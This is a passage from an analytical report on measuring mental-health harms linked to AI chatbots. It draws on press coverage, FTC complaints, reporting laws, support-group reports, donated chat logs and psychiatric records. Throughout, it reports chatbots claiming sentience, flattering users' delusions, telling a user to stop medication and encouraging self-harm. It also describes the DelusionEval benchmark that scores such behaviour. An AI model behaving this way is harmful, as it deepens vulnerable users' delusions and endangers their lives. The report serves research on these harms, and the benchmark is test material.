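Only four of the 71 articles mentioned an alternative explanation, and 38 did not make clear whether the person had a history of mental illness. Most journalists worded causal claims carefully, though, using "alleged" as the main causal term in 33 of 61 articles and "caused" in only five.

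Chung and colleagues searched for articles from November 2022 onwards, but all the articles they included appeared between 16 September 2025 and 19 January 2026, presumably because Google News ranked recent stories higher. The sample therefore misses the spring of 2025, when the press published many of its first stories about chatbot delusions.

### Why suicide and lawsuits dominate

A suicide has a date, and grieving relatives may have the dead person's phone and a strong wish to explain what happened. If they sue, the lawsuit puts names, dates and quotations from the chats into a public document, and each stage of the case gives journalists a reason to write about it again. Lawyers presumably prefer cases with grave harm and good records, which narrows the selection further. Chung and colleagues recorded information on legal action for 45 of the 71 articles in their sample. Of those 45,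 42 mentioned a lawsuit, so at least 59% of the whole sample did.

Emotional dependence is harder for incident databases and the press to capture. A person who gradually stops seeing friends can't say which day it happened, and is unlikely to find a lawyer who will take the case. It would also be hard to meet the AI Incident Database's requirement of a specific event with a documented consequence. Chung and colleagues described the chatbot use in nine articles as emotionally dependent, but in those articles the dependence was the background to a crisis.

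The search would also have missed most stories about dependence alone. Every article had to match a term such as "suicide", "psychosis", "delusion" or "hospitalization", and the list didn't include "addiction", "loneliness" or "dependence". This partly explains why the results include almost none of these stories, and it would be wrong to conclude that journalists never write them.

Delusions reach the press more often, but mainly when they end badly. Someone who spends three weeks convinced of a great discovery, then recovers and feels foolish, has good reason to keep quiet. If the person ends up in hospital, more people know about the delusion, and a relative may talk to a reporter.

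### What the databases do well

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to present incident counts as comparative safety rates without knowing how many people were exposed, and they say that a country with no records may still have had incidents. They do not claim to measure prevalence, so criticism of the counts should be directed mainly at people who turn them into rates.

A few well-documented cases are enough to show that a new kind of harm exists, even if nobody knows how many people were exposed to it. The OECD's monitor had an entry on spiritual delusions dated 20 May 2025, about two months before Buck and Maheux recruited the young adults for their survey. Reddit users and journalists had noticed the pattern first, but a regulator who followed the monitor could have learned of it without reading every news outlet. Doctors often discover rare side effects of drugs similarly, from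 individual reports outside clinical trials.

Editors of the AI Incident Database store the full text of each source without rewriting it, and attach later corrections and court rulings to the same incident. A researcher can check what a newspaper originally reported even if the article has since disappeared.

The lists can also reflect which topics the press chooses to cover. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the OECD monitor's contents into 14 themes, including child safety and health, and tracks each theme's share of coverage. A theme's share can fall while the number of people harmed rises, if journalists are covering other topics.

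In 2025 the OECD was developing a form for people to submit incidents themselves. It might bring in reports from families who don't want to talk to a journalist, though they would still have to know it exists.

### Complaints to the FTC

People can complain to the FTC without going through a journalist or lawyer. Gizmodo used a freedom of information request to obtain a year of complaints about ChatGPT, up to mid-2025, for *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*. Many of the 93 complaints had nothing to do with mental health. Some people couldn't cancel a subscription, and one person said that advice on feeding a puppy had made the dog sick.

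Gizmodo printed eight complaints, at least three of which describe delusions, but did not report how many complaints involved delusions in total. A mother in Utah wrote that ChatGPT was telling her delusional son not to take his medication and that his parents were dangerous. A user in Louisiana alleged that it had "intentionally induced an ongoing state of delusion". A user in Virginia had gone without sleep for more than 24 hours, believing that assassins were after them.

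Three out of 93 would be about 3%, but that is a minimum, because Gizmodo picked the most striking complaints and the other 85 remain unpublished. The reporters could not verify any of the complaints because the FTC had removed personal details.

Even with all 93 complaints, it would be hard to decide which ones to count. A user in North Carolina complained that the company had stolen their "soulprint" and used it to update ChatGPT. The complaint never mentions a delusion, but a psychiatrist might suspect one. A strict count of complaints alleging delusions would include the one from the mother in Utah, who could report her son's delusion because she didn't share it. It would leave out the North Carolina user and anyone else who still believes what the chatbot told them.

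She also told the FTC that she had been unable to find a contact number for the company. Others may have given up at that point, or never thought to report a mental health crisis to a consumer protection agency. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users worldwide at the time, so 93 American complaints on all subjects is very few. The FTC adjusts its fraud figures for underreporting, but it can't do the same here because nobody has measured how often people harmed by chatbots complain.

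The agency can also demand information from companies. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven of them, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, to explain, among other things, how they make money from user engagement and limit harm to children. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reported further demands in October 2026. Such demands could uncover complaints that users sent only to the companies, but each is a separate inquiry that creates no lasting duty to report.

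### What companies have to report

American drug makers must keep monitoring a product for harm after it reaches the market. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Dangers of AI Chatbots* (2025), by the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a co-author, calls for similar monitoring of chatbots, with continuous surveillance and public reporting of adverse effects. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees drugs and medical devices, had not authorised any chatbot for mental health care as of November 2026, according to a *Science & Tech Spotlight* from GAO, the US Congress's audit office. People who use ChatGPT as a therapist are therefore using a product that has not gone through the FDA's system.

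California's companion chatbot law, passed in 2025, creates a narrower duty. It covers companies that offer California users a chatbot able to meet social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts customer service bots and some other products. General assistants such as ChatGPT can also fall under it, according to *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis for state legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

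Under LegiScan's *Bill Text*, the duty to report begins on 1 July 2027. Each company must then tell the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year how many times it referred users to a crisis service in the previous calendar year, and describe its procedures for handling suicidal thoughts. Under the statute in Counsel Stack's *Cal. Business and Professions Code § 22603* (2026), the report may contain nothing else. The figures will therefore omit users with delusions or a severe dependence who never mention suicide or self-harm.

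The number of referrals is also a poor measure of danger. Suppose two companies' chatbots each receive 1,000 messages from suicidal users, and the first chatbot answers 900 of them with a referral while the second does so for 300. The second company will look better because it reports fewer referrals, although its chatbot failed to give one in response to 700 messages. One user can also trigger many referrals.

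According to a California Legislature analysis, an earlier version of the bill would have required companies to report how often they detected suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot itself raised the subject of suicide. The second number would have described the product's behaviour, which referral counts do not.

California's rules are still changing. The bill that the committee analysed in April 2026 proposed an additional annual report, from 2028, on conversations that a company had paused because a user seemed likely to harm themselves or someone else. In September, Governor Gavin Newsom signed further laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026: *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*).

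The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a broader definition of harm. Providers of "high-risk" AI systems must notify national authorities of serious incidents, including deaths and serious harm to health. The general deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death. But the high-risk list mostly covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and an ordinary companion app doesn't obviously belong on it. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk systems, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for them.

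A separate duty in the Act is more relevant to general assistants. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A psychotic episode that put a user in hospital could qualify, but the company would first have to learn of it and its possible link to the model. If the patient says nothing and hospital staff never ask about chatbots, the company will probably have nothing to report. California's count doesn't depend on complaints because the company can take it from its own systems, so it can include a suicidal user who has told only the chatbot, provided the chatbot detects the danger.

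## Support-group reports and donated chat logs

The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, takes reports directly from chatbot users and their families, so they don't have to interest a journalist or a lawyer first. Researchers at King's College London have analysed the reports sent through its web form. A Stanford-led team has studied chat logs, many of them from the group's members.

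### How people reach the group

Etienne Brisson, a business coach in Quebec, started the group in 2025, while his uncle was in hospital with a delusion about ChatGPT. He looked for similar stories on Reddit, messaged about 25 people in the first week and heard back from about ten. Six of their stories involved a death or a hospital stay, according to Michigan Public's *AI chatbots upended their lives. Now they're finding support from each other* (2026). By 2026 the group had about 400 members, including users and relatives, according to The Hustle's *Meet the guys you call when AI breaks your brain*.

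Some members found the group through the press. James, who lives in New York State, had spent $900 on a computer to free ChatGPT from OpenAI. He still believed ChatGPT was alive when he read a newspaper story about Allan Brooks, a Toronto recruiter who thought he had used it to create a new kind of mathematics. James recognised his own experience in the story and contacted the group. His friends had known he was excited about an AI project but not how deeply he was involved, so they would have struggled to report the harm for him. Someone whose delusion doesn't resemble a published story may take longer to recognise it.

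The group also connects people with lawyers and mental health professionals, according to The National's *AI users are reporting spirals into paranoia, delusion and psychosis* (2025). Brooks, who became the group's first employee, is suing OpenAI. Anyone who might sue has a reason to stress the chatbot's role, and members who swap stories may come to describe their experiences in similar terms, as former cult members sometimes do. It is unclear how much either of these influences has affected the reports.

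### Coding the 185 reports

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, started with 137 first-hand and 100 second-hand reports that the group received between 7 August 2025 and 2 February 2026. After removing duplicates, empty responses and reports with too little detail, they had 95 first-hand and 90 second-hand accounts. Close relatives had sent 40 of the second-hand reports and partners 27.

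This screening removed 31% of the first-hand reports but only 10% of the second-hand ones. People who are ashamed or still confused may write less, so the screening could have excluded some of the people who are hardest to reach.

Two raters with clinical experience read each report and marked each feature as present, possibly mentioned, not mentioned or explicitly absent. A third person settled disagreements. The raters found delusions present in 102 of the 185 reports (55.1%). The most common belief among those 102 was that the AI was conscious.

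The raters often disagreed about delusions. They chose the same category for 70.8% of reports, but two people who labelled reports at random would also agree some of the time. Cohen's kappa allows for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For delusions, the raters agreed on 70.8% of the 185 reports and kappa was 0.52, which implies a chance agreement of about 39%, since (0.708 − 0.39) / (1 − 0.39) = 0.52. They disagreed on about 54 reports, although some of those disagreements may have been between "present" and "possibly mentioned".

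Kappa can be low even when raw agreement is high. The raters agreed on 93.5% of reports about whether the user had harmed someone else, but kappa was only 0.27. Few reports described such harm, so two people who nearly always answered "no" would mostly agree anyway.

Morrin and colleagues suggest that delusions were hard to code because the accounts were brief and didn't always describe how firmly the person held the belief. Having a third rater settle disagreements doesn't supply the missing details, so the figure of 102 is approximate.

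The paper's ratio of 11 men to 5 women also calls for caution, because gender was known for only 80 people, 74 of them from second-hand reports. The form for relatives asked "What is your gender?", so some relatives may have given their own gender instead of the affected person's.

The paper also found that most of the harm with a known date began between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that OpenAI acknowledged in April that an update had made its GPT-4o model overly flattering. But the form opened in August 2025, and people may be more likely to report recent harm.

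### Why relatives and users report different things

| Feature | First-hand reports (95) | Second-hand reports (90) |
|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 30.5% | 84.4% |
| Loss of insight | 22.1% | 60.0% |
| Relationship breakdown | 18.9% | 47.8% |
| Belief that the AI is conscious | 16.8% | 45.6% |
| Delusions | 48.4% | 62.2% |
| Admission to hospital | 20.0% | 22.2% |
| Compulsive chatbot use | 21.1% | 4.4% |
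| Chatbot encouraged harm | 21.1% | 1.1% |
| Previous psychiatric diagnosis | 54.7% | 8.9% |

Isolation differs by 53.9 percentage points between the two kinds of report, and loss of insight by 37.9. One explanation is that relatives can see problems the affected person doesn't recognize. People who still believe a delusion are unlikely to fill in a form about harm, so most first-hand reports of delusions presumably come from people who have regained some insight.

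Even people who report their own experiences seem to leave things out. Loss of insight is part of having a delusion, yet the raters recorded delusions in 46 first-hand reports and loss of insight in only 21. In the second-hand reports, they recorded delusions in 56 and loss of insight in 54.

Users report things that relatives miss. They mentioned compulsive use far more often than relatives did, and 20 users said the chatbot had encouraged harm, compared with one relative. A husband may notice that his wife is awake at three in the morning without knowing what the chatbot is telling her. Users' own reports are therefore the better source on manipulation, and probably on some aspects of emotional dependence.

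Another possibility is that relatives report more serious cases. All four deaths by suicide and all 11 divorces were in second-hand reports. But the two groups reported similar rates of hospital admission and of involuntary admission (8.4% and 8.9%), and users mentioned suicidal thoughts slightly more often. With so few reports, the true difference in admissions could still be ten percentage points. Severity may explain part of the gap in relationship breakdown, but it is a weak explanation for the gap in insight.

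The questions may also have affected the results. The form for relatives asked whether the person had become isolated, with answers from "Yes, significantly" to "Not at all", and listed isolation again among harms to tick. It also asked whether the person had said the AI was conscious. It did not ask about previous diagnoses, which probably explains most of the 46-point gap in the last row of the table. Different questions could produce a similarly large gap in reports of isolation, so that gap is poor evidence that relatives notice more unless users had the same prompts.

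Although boxes for "Psychosis" and "Delusions" may have encouraged relatives to describe a loss of insight, their form had no specific question about it, so the raters had to infer it from what relatives wrote. Compared with the gap in isolation, the gap in insight is therefore better evidence that second-hand reports reveal something users can't report themselves.

Combined percentages depend on how many users and how many relatives reply. The paper's overall figure for loss of insight, across 185 reports, is 40.5%. If each group's rate had stayed the same, the figure would have been 29% with 150 users and 35 relatives, and 53% with 35 users and 150 relatives.

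Neither support-group reports nor donated chat logs reach a person who has lost insight into their condition and has nobody close enough to notice. Morrin and colleagues describe their results as an early warning of possible harms. They did not set out to estimate how common the harms are or to show that chatbots caused them.

### What 19 users' chat logs contain

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* analysed 391,562 messages from 19 people. Between September 2025 and January 2026, the Stanford-led team invited people to upload their logs if they felt chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. The Human Line Project supplied more logs, with identifying details removed, and journalists referred some participants. The team left out logs that weren't in English, were hard to process or showed no evidence of delusions.

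The researchers read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for what a message might contain. They chose the codes partly because the behaviours they described were common in these logs. A language model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, then scored each message from 0 to 10 on how well it matched a code, using the three previous messages as context. For most codes, a score of 7 or more counted as a match.

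By this method, 15.5% of users' messages showed delusional thinking. The chatbot claimed or implied it was sentient in 21.2% of its messages, and treated the user or their ideas as grandly important in 37.5%. When users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, it discouraged self-harm or pointed them to help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged self-harm or helped them with it in 9.9%.

Conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest. The chatbot's affection may have kept users talking, but users may also have become romantic in the conversations they were already enjoying most.

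To check Gemini, the researchers labelled 560 messages themselves, with three people judging each one. The model matched the majority on 77.9% of them, with a kappa of 0.57. Agreement among the researchers was only slightly higher, with a kappa of 0.61.

But half of those 560 were messages that Gemini had already flagged, and it did less well on the 280 that the researchers drew at random. The researchers agreed with only 19 of the 49 it flagged, and they found six matches that it missed. Gemini's count was therefore almost twice their total of 25. These numbers combine all 28 codes, so they can't be used to correct the 15.5% figure, but they suggest that many of the published rates are too high.

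The researchers checked the most serious codes more carefully. Two of them read every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and kept 69 of the 81 flagged for suicidal thoughts and 82 of the 133 flagged for violent thoughts. This check could not find any messages that Gemini had failed to flag.

### Why 15.5% says nothing about users in general

The researchers excluded logs without delusions, so all 19 users showed delusional thinking. The 15.5% measures how often it appeared in their messages and can't be used to estimate how many such users there are.

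Suppose a million people each send a chatbot 1,000 messages, and those with delusions show them in 15.5% of their messages. A study of only the deluded users' logs would get the same result in both rows of this invented example.

| Users with delusions | Share of all users | Share of all messages showing delusions | Result of a study of deluded users only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.00155% | 15.5% |
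| 10,000 | 1% | 0.155% | 15.5% |

Even among the 19, a few people account for much of the data. One supplied 121,415 messages, or 31% of the total, while the smallest log had 125. Five people donated only one conversation each, perhaps the one in which things went wrong.

The study also had no comparison group of unharmed users. According to the paper, several codes can match messages from people without delusions, and the codes can't be used to decide who is deluded. Without ordinary users' logs, we can't tell from this study whether it is unusual for 21.2% of chatbot messages to contain claims of sentience.

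The logs suggest that written reports leave out a lot. In 18 of the 19 logs, the chatbot claimed to be sentient or to have feelings, but only 29.5% of the first-hand reports to the Human Line Project mentioned a claim of consciousness. Part of this gap must come from differences between the samples, since fewer than half of those reports described a delusion. Even so, a person summarising months of conversation on a web form could easily leave out something the chatbot said repeatedly.

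The two studies aren't independent, because both relied on the Human Line Project. Futurism quotes Brisson as saying the log findings "are consistent with what we have seen in the 350 cases" submitted to his group. Some of the same people may be in both sources, so this is weaker confirmation than it sounds. Yang, Schoenwald and colleagues (2026) also interviewed many of the 19 users for *AI-Induced Delusional Spirals*. The users' accounts matched the logs, which is a useful check on those cases but adds few new ones.

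### Who donates chat logs

Researchers usually know nothing about the people who decline to donate their chat logs. In *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), Zhang and colleagues could compare non-donors with donors because everyone had first answered the same survey. They recruited 1,131 Character.AI users through Prolific and offered a $20 bonus for chat logs. Only 237 (21%) donated.

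A logistic regression estimated how each characteristic was related to donating, with the others held constant. Raising e to the power of a characteristic's coefficient gives the number by which a one-unit increase in that characteristic multiplies the odds of donating. The odds are the probability of donating divided by the probability of not donating.

| Characteristic | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | Effect on donation |
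|---|---|---|---|
| Being single | 0.40 | 1.49 | More likely |
| More self-disclosure to chatbots | 0.38 | 1.46 | More likely |
| Longer history of use | 0.25 | 1.28 | More likely |
| Higher wellbeing | −0.19 | 0.83 | Less likely |
| More intense use | −0.57 | 0.57 | Less likely |

If one user had a 21% chance of donating, an otherwise similar user one unit higher on the intensity scale would have about a 13% chance. The study found no clear effect of age, gender, the size of a person's social network or using chatbots mainly for companionship.

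According to a sentence below the supplement's regression table, donors used chatbots more intensely than non-donors, but the table and its caption show the opposite. The sentence may be a mistake, or it may describe donors before adjustment for the other characteristics. People who confide in chatbots a lot probably also use them a lot, so donors could be heavier users on average even if intense use itself makes donation less likely.

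These patterns could bias a study of harm in opposite directions. Donors had lower wellbeing than similar non-donors, so their logs may contain more distress. But the intensity scale includes time spent chatting and feeling "out of touch" without the chatbot, both relevant to emotional dependence. If intense users hold back their logs, donated chats may under-represent dependence. Donors could also remove sensitive passages before uploading.

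The researchers tried to correct for this with a Heckman selection model, which estimates how likely each person is to donate and adjusts the results accordingly. Its donation equation included length of use, gender, age and relationship status. It left out self-disclosure, intensity and wellbeing, although all three had predicted donation in the first regression. The method can account for factors missing from the equation, but only under strong assumptions about how they relate to the outcome.

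The Stanford-led team could not make even this correction for its 19 users, because it had no survey of the people who didn't send logs. The characteristics that matter may also differ between the two studies. Someone who uploads a log for $20 may have different motives from someone who wants to show what a chatbot did to them, and a person who fears being labelled mentally ill may refuse to take part in either study.

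### Comparing logs with medical records

Neither a web form nor a chat log can confirm a diagnosis. López González reports in *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis* that the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their psychiatric history and treatment records.

Heavy chatbot use might trigger or worsen psychosis, but UCSF psychiatrist Karthik Sarma points out that it might also be a symptom, like the frequent showers one of his patients takes when becoming manic.

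Dates could help distinguish these possibilities. If a patient's records describe delusions in March and the log shows heavy use began in May, the chatbot can't have started them. The opposite order would be harder to interpret, because people often sleep badly and behave unusually for weeks before a doctor diagnoses psychosis. Heavy use that begins before the diagnosis may already be a symptom.

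A log can also show who introduced an idea. The case report *You're Not Crazy* describes a woman whom UCSF doctors treated and who believed she could reach her dead brother through a chatbot. She had urged the chatbot to use "magical realism energy". It told her that a "full consciousness download" of him was impossible, but also that "digital resurrection tools" were "emerging in real life". A form that recorded only whether the chatbot had validated her belief would omit both its warning and her part in the exchange.

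Sarma hopes to find warning signs of a crisis in the logs, which companies could use to restrict a user's access or alert a child's parents. Signs that predict crises among psychiatric patients might produce many false alarms among ordinary users, who are far less likely to be in crisis. The study will also miss people who never see a psychiatrist, and patients may refuse to let researchers link their private chats to their medical records.

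### Using old conversations to test new models

Donated logs can also show how a different chatbot would have responded to the same messages. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) presents a test built from the conversations of 18 of the 19 users. The test contains 589 excerpts, mostly about 20 messages long, and covers 16 chatbot behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

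In the test, a model receives the real conversation up to and including one of the user's messages, then writes the next reply. A second language model checks that reply for the behaviour in question. The test then replaces the reply with the original chatbot's and moves on to the user's next message, so every model is tested on the same conversations.

All the models showed some of the harmful behaviours, but the rates varied widely. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion or claiming sentience, in 15.6% of cases, compared with 64.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant cases, while a small Qwen model did so in 5.0%. Newer and larger models were not consistently safer.

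Longer conversations made some behaviours worse. When Moore and colleagues added 350 earlier messages, the rate at which models failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. The public version of the test uses only short excerpts because they could not reliably remove identifying details from longer ones. This version may therefore underestimate how badly a model behaves after weeks of conversation.

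The original replies are a misleading baseline because the researchers selected excerpts in which the original chatbot had behaved badly. Those replies showed delusional behaviours in 86.2% of cases. When the researchers reran GPT-4o, which had written most of them, on the same excerpts, its rate was 50.3%, a fairer comparison for GPT-5.4's 15.6%.

The test can't show how a conversation would have continued with a new model. If the new model had told James that it wasn't alive, he might have closed the chat, argued with it or switched to another chatbot. In the test, the user's next message always responds to the original chatbot, even when the new model has said the opposite.

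## Patient records and clinicians' reports

Hospitals and clinics hold notes on some people who would never fill in a support group's form or donate a chat log. Researchers can search those notes without asking anyone to come forward, and can find cases even when the patient doesn't think a chatbot did any harm. But they can find only cases where the chatbot came up at an appointment and a clinician wrote it down.

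### Two searches of patient records

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard, of Aarhus University, searched more than ten million notes that staff had written on the 53,974 patients who had contact with the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and likely misspellings suggested by ChatGPT, such as "chatboot" and "ChatJPT". This is the Danish study that the OECD monitor recorded as a single incident.

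Only 181 notes matched, or about one in 59,000. They concerned 126 patients. Two of the researchers read the notes separately, discussed their disagreements and concluded that chatbot use might have harmed 38 of the patients. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that 11 of the 38 had worsening delusions, six had suicidal thoughts or had asked about methods of self-harm, and five had an eating disorder and used chatbots to fixate on calories. The other 16 had problems such as mania, obsessions or depression. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in seemingly constructive ways, such as to understand their symptoms or feel less lonely.

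The threshold for harm was low, so a patient who had asked a chatbot about suicide methods could count as harmed, whatever the chatbot answered. The researchers were not allowed to describe individual cases because readers might have recognised the patients, so outsiders can't judge how strong the link to the chatbot was.

Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) ran the second search at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, Tennessee. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* covers 215,712 people who had received mental health care there between December 2022 and April 2026. The search terms were broader, and an earlier version of the study, *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting*, gives "ChatGPT" and "AI" as examples. The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder,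 discarded accidental matches and sorted the remaining 73 patients into three groups.

| Group | Patients | In their first psychotic episode |
|---|---|---|
| "AI psychosis": chatbot use that made psychosis worse | 28 | 17 (61%) |
| Delusions about AI, but no documented chatbot use | 28 | 8 (29%) |
| Neutral use, such as looking up recipes | 17 | 3 (18%) |

Separating the first two groups matters because people with psychosis often build delusions around whatever technology is current. John Torous, a Harvard psychiatrist, points out in Harvard Gazette's *What to make of ‘AI psychosis’?* (2026) that patients have long believed the radio or television was talking to them. Counting everyone with a delusion about AI would have raised the total from 28 to 56. However, "no documented use" may only mean that nobody asked, so some of the second group could have had AI-associated delusions too.

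The raters also judged what part the chatbot had played in the 28 cases of AI psychosis. In their judgment, it had amplified existing or emerging symptoms in 18 cases and was the object of the delusion in six. They classed it as a catalyst in only three, meaning that it had brought on symptoms in a previously healthy person. The remaining case fitted none of the categories. The raters worked only from clinicians' notes, and Bergson and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has clinically validated their rating system.

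Clinicians documented 24 of the 28 cases after May 2024, when OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for flattering its users. About 57% of the study period fell after the release, so if cases were spread evenly, there would have been about 16. But chatbot use was growing over those years, and clinicians were probably becoming more alert to it. Clinicians named ChatGPT in their notes in only 15 of the 28 cases, so the timing is weak evidence that GPT-4o in particular was responsible.

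### Comparing the two rates

The Danish figure is 38 out of 53,974 patients, or about 0.07%, and the Vanderbilt figure is 28 out of 215,712, or 0.013%. The two teams counted different things, so these rates don't show that chatbots harm Danish patients five times as often.

| | Denmark | Vanderbilt |
|---|---|---|
| Period | September 2022 to June 2025 | December 2022 to April 2026 |
| Search terms | "Chatbot", "ChatGPT" and misspellings | A range of AI-related words |
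| Who could be a case | Any psychiatric patient | Patients with a psychotic disorder |
| Harms included | Any possible worsening of mental health | Worsening of psychosis |
| Cases | 38 | 28 |
| Share of all patients | 0.07% | 0.013% |

Most of the gap disappears if the Danish count includes only delusions. That leaves 11 of 53,974 patients, or 0.020%. With so few cases, chance variation alone makes the 95% confidence interval wide, at about 0.010% to 0.036%, and it overlaps with the Vanderbilt interval of about 0.009% to 0.019%.

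That doesn't make 0.01% or 0.02% a reliable figure. The Vanderbilt search used more terms and ended ten months later, after a period of heavier chatbot use, which should have raised its rate. But its patients may have been less ill on average than those in a specialist psychiatric service, which would have lowered it. Nobody knows how far these differences offset each other.

The choice of denominator has a larger effect. Only patients with a psychotic disorder could count as cases at Vanderbilt, but the 0.013% is a share of all 215,712 patients who received mental health care. If, hypothetically, 10,000 of them had a psychotic disorder, the 28 cases would be 0.28% of that group. Both studies also include patients whose only visit was in early 2023, when few people had used a chatbot for long, so a rate for 2026 alone could be much higher.

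Neither figure is a rate for chatbot users, most of whom are not psychiatric patients. Bergson and colleagues say that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimate of 0.07%, but OpenAI's estimate is a share of weekly ChatGPT users, not of patients. The Danish rate is also 0.07%, but this is a coincidence.

### How much do the records miss?

In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says he believes the Danish study found only "the tip of the iceberg". He has good reason to, since staff did not systematically ask patients about chatbots, and the search would have missed a note about Replika or Gemini unless it also contained the word "chatbot". Notes describing possible harm became more common over time, which Østergaard attributes partly to staff becoming more aware of the technology. If so, earlier notes probably missed more cases than later ones.

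Torous, who specialises in treating psychosis, expected a wave of patients at his Boston clinic when he read about "AI psychosis" in the news, but it never came. He told the Harvard Gazette that emergency departments and outpatient clinics were seeing something very different from what the press described. A psychiatrist named Taylor had heard of cases in which a chatbot had triggered psychosis but had not yet treated one, according to University of Michigan Medical School's *AI and psychosis*. Clinicians at Vanderbilt, however, had noticed more patients arriving with AI-related delusions and searched the records for that reason, according to Psychiatric News' *AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode* (2026).

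These views conflict less than they appear to. Torous is confident that chatbots very rarely act as a catalyst, and the Vanderbilt raters found only three such cases in more than three years. Torous thinks chatbots more often amplify or shape an existing delusion, or become its object. Østergaard's iceberg includes every kind of worsening, and it covers eating disorders and suicidal thoughts as well as delusions.

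One of Torous's arguments is weak, though. He says people are not coming to hospital and saying "AI caused this", but patients who have lost insight would not say so. They might praise the chatbot as the only one who understood their discovery, or never mention it, and a doctor who didn't ask about it would see an ordinary case of psychosis.

The total number of new patients would be better evidence. If chatbots often triggered psychosis in healthy people, clinics would be treating more first episodes, even if no patient ever mentioned a chatbot. But only a large effect would be visible. In a hypothetical service that treats 400 first episodes a year, the total could easily rise or fall by 40 through chance, which would hide 20 extra cases caused by chatbots. The absence of a large increase is therefore a reason to doubt that chatbots are causing severe psychosis on a large scale. It is little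 evidence about whether existing patients are getting worse, or about people who never see a psychiatrist.

Østergaard also can't estimate the total number of cases from the 38 in the notes, because nobody has measured what share of cases clinicians write down. The notes are even less informative about emotional dependence. Vanderbilt's search excluded anyone without a psychotic disorder. The Danish team sorted its cases by psychiatric symptom, so a lonely patient who had given up friends for a companion app might have been counted under depression, if at all.

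### First-episode patients

Of the 28 Vanderbilt patients with AI psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that such people might be vulnerable because the early symptoms are confusing, and people who are "hungry for answers" may turn to a chatbot that confirms their interpretation. She said someone who has lived with schizophrenia for 20 years may already recognise the signs.

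Another possibility is that clinicians question first-episode patients more fully. When someone becomes psychotic for the first time, doctors usually ask about drugs, sleep, stress and recent behaviour to find out what has changed. They may also talk to the family. When a patient with a long history of schizophrenia relapses, doctors may first check whether the patient stopped taking medication.

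If clinicians learn about chatbot harm more often in first-episode patients than in established ones, the result would be ascertainment bias, which Bergson and colleagues list among their study's limitations. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 first-episode patients and 1,000 established ones, and a chatbot has worsened the psychosis of 20 people in each group. If clinicians find out about 60% of the first-episode cases and 20% of the others, the notes will contain 12 cases in first-episode patients and four in established ones. Three-quarters of the recorded cases would be first episodes, although the risk was the same in both groups.

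The group with neutral chatbot use seems to offer a check on whether clinicians just asked first-episode patients more about chatbots. If they had, they should also have recorded more harmless use among these patients, but only three of the 17 neutral users were in a first episode. The two groups were also close in age, with medians of 27.5 and 29, so youth doesn't explain the difference.

The check is not conclusive, because harmless and harmful use may get into the notes in different ways. A clinician looking for the cause of a first episode has a reason to record that the patient stayed up all night with ChatGPT, but little reason to record that the patient asked it for a recipe. Passing remarks about recipes are more likely to appear in the longer records of established patients, who could dominate the neutral group for that reason alone. With only 17 people in that group, a few different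 notes could also have changed the result considerably.

A larger number of first episodes does not necessarily mean that chatbots caused them. The raters classed the chatbot as a catalyst in only three of the 28 cases, so in most of the 17 first episodes they must have judged that symptoms were already emerging or that the patient had not been healthy before. Twenty-five of the 28 patients had taken psychiatric medication at some point.

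### A share of clinicians is not a share of patients

Asking clinicians directly is quicker than searching notes, and they may remember patients whose chatbot use they never wrote down. The American Psychological Association surveyed licensed psychologists in April 2026 and received 1,242 replies. Of those who replied, 36% reported some dependency on a chatbot among their patients, and 15% said their patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions, according to the association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals*.

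Both percentages exclude psychologists whose patients had no ongoing conversations with chatbots. Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* states this but shortens "distorted thinking or delusions" to "delusional thinking". Psychologists often use "distorted thinking" for habits that are common in depression and are not delusions, such as assuming that one mistake makes you a failure. The 15% could therefore include many patients with no sign of psychosis.

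A psychologist also needs only one such patient to answer yes. Suppose that each psychologist sees n patients and that each patient independently has probability p of developing the problem. The chance that none of them does is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the share of psychologists with at least one case is:

s = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Rearranging gives the share of patients:

p = 1 − (1 − s)^(1/n)

With s = 15% and n = 50, p is about 0.3%. The survey did not report how many patients each psychologist sees, so the table shows p under different assumptions.

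| Patients per psychologist (assumed) | If 15% of psychologists have a case | If 36% of psychologists have a case |
|---|---|---|
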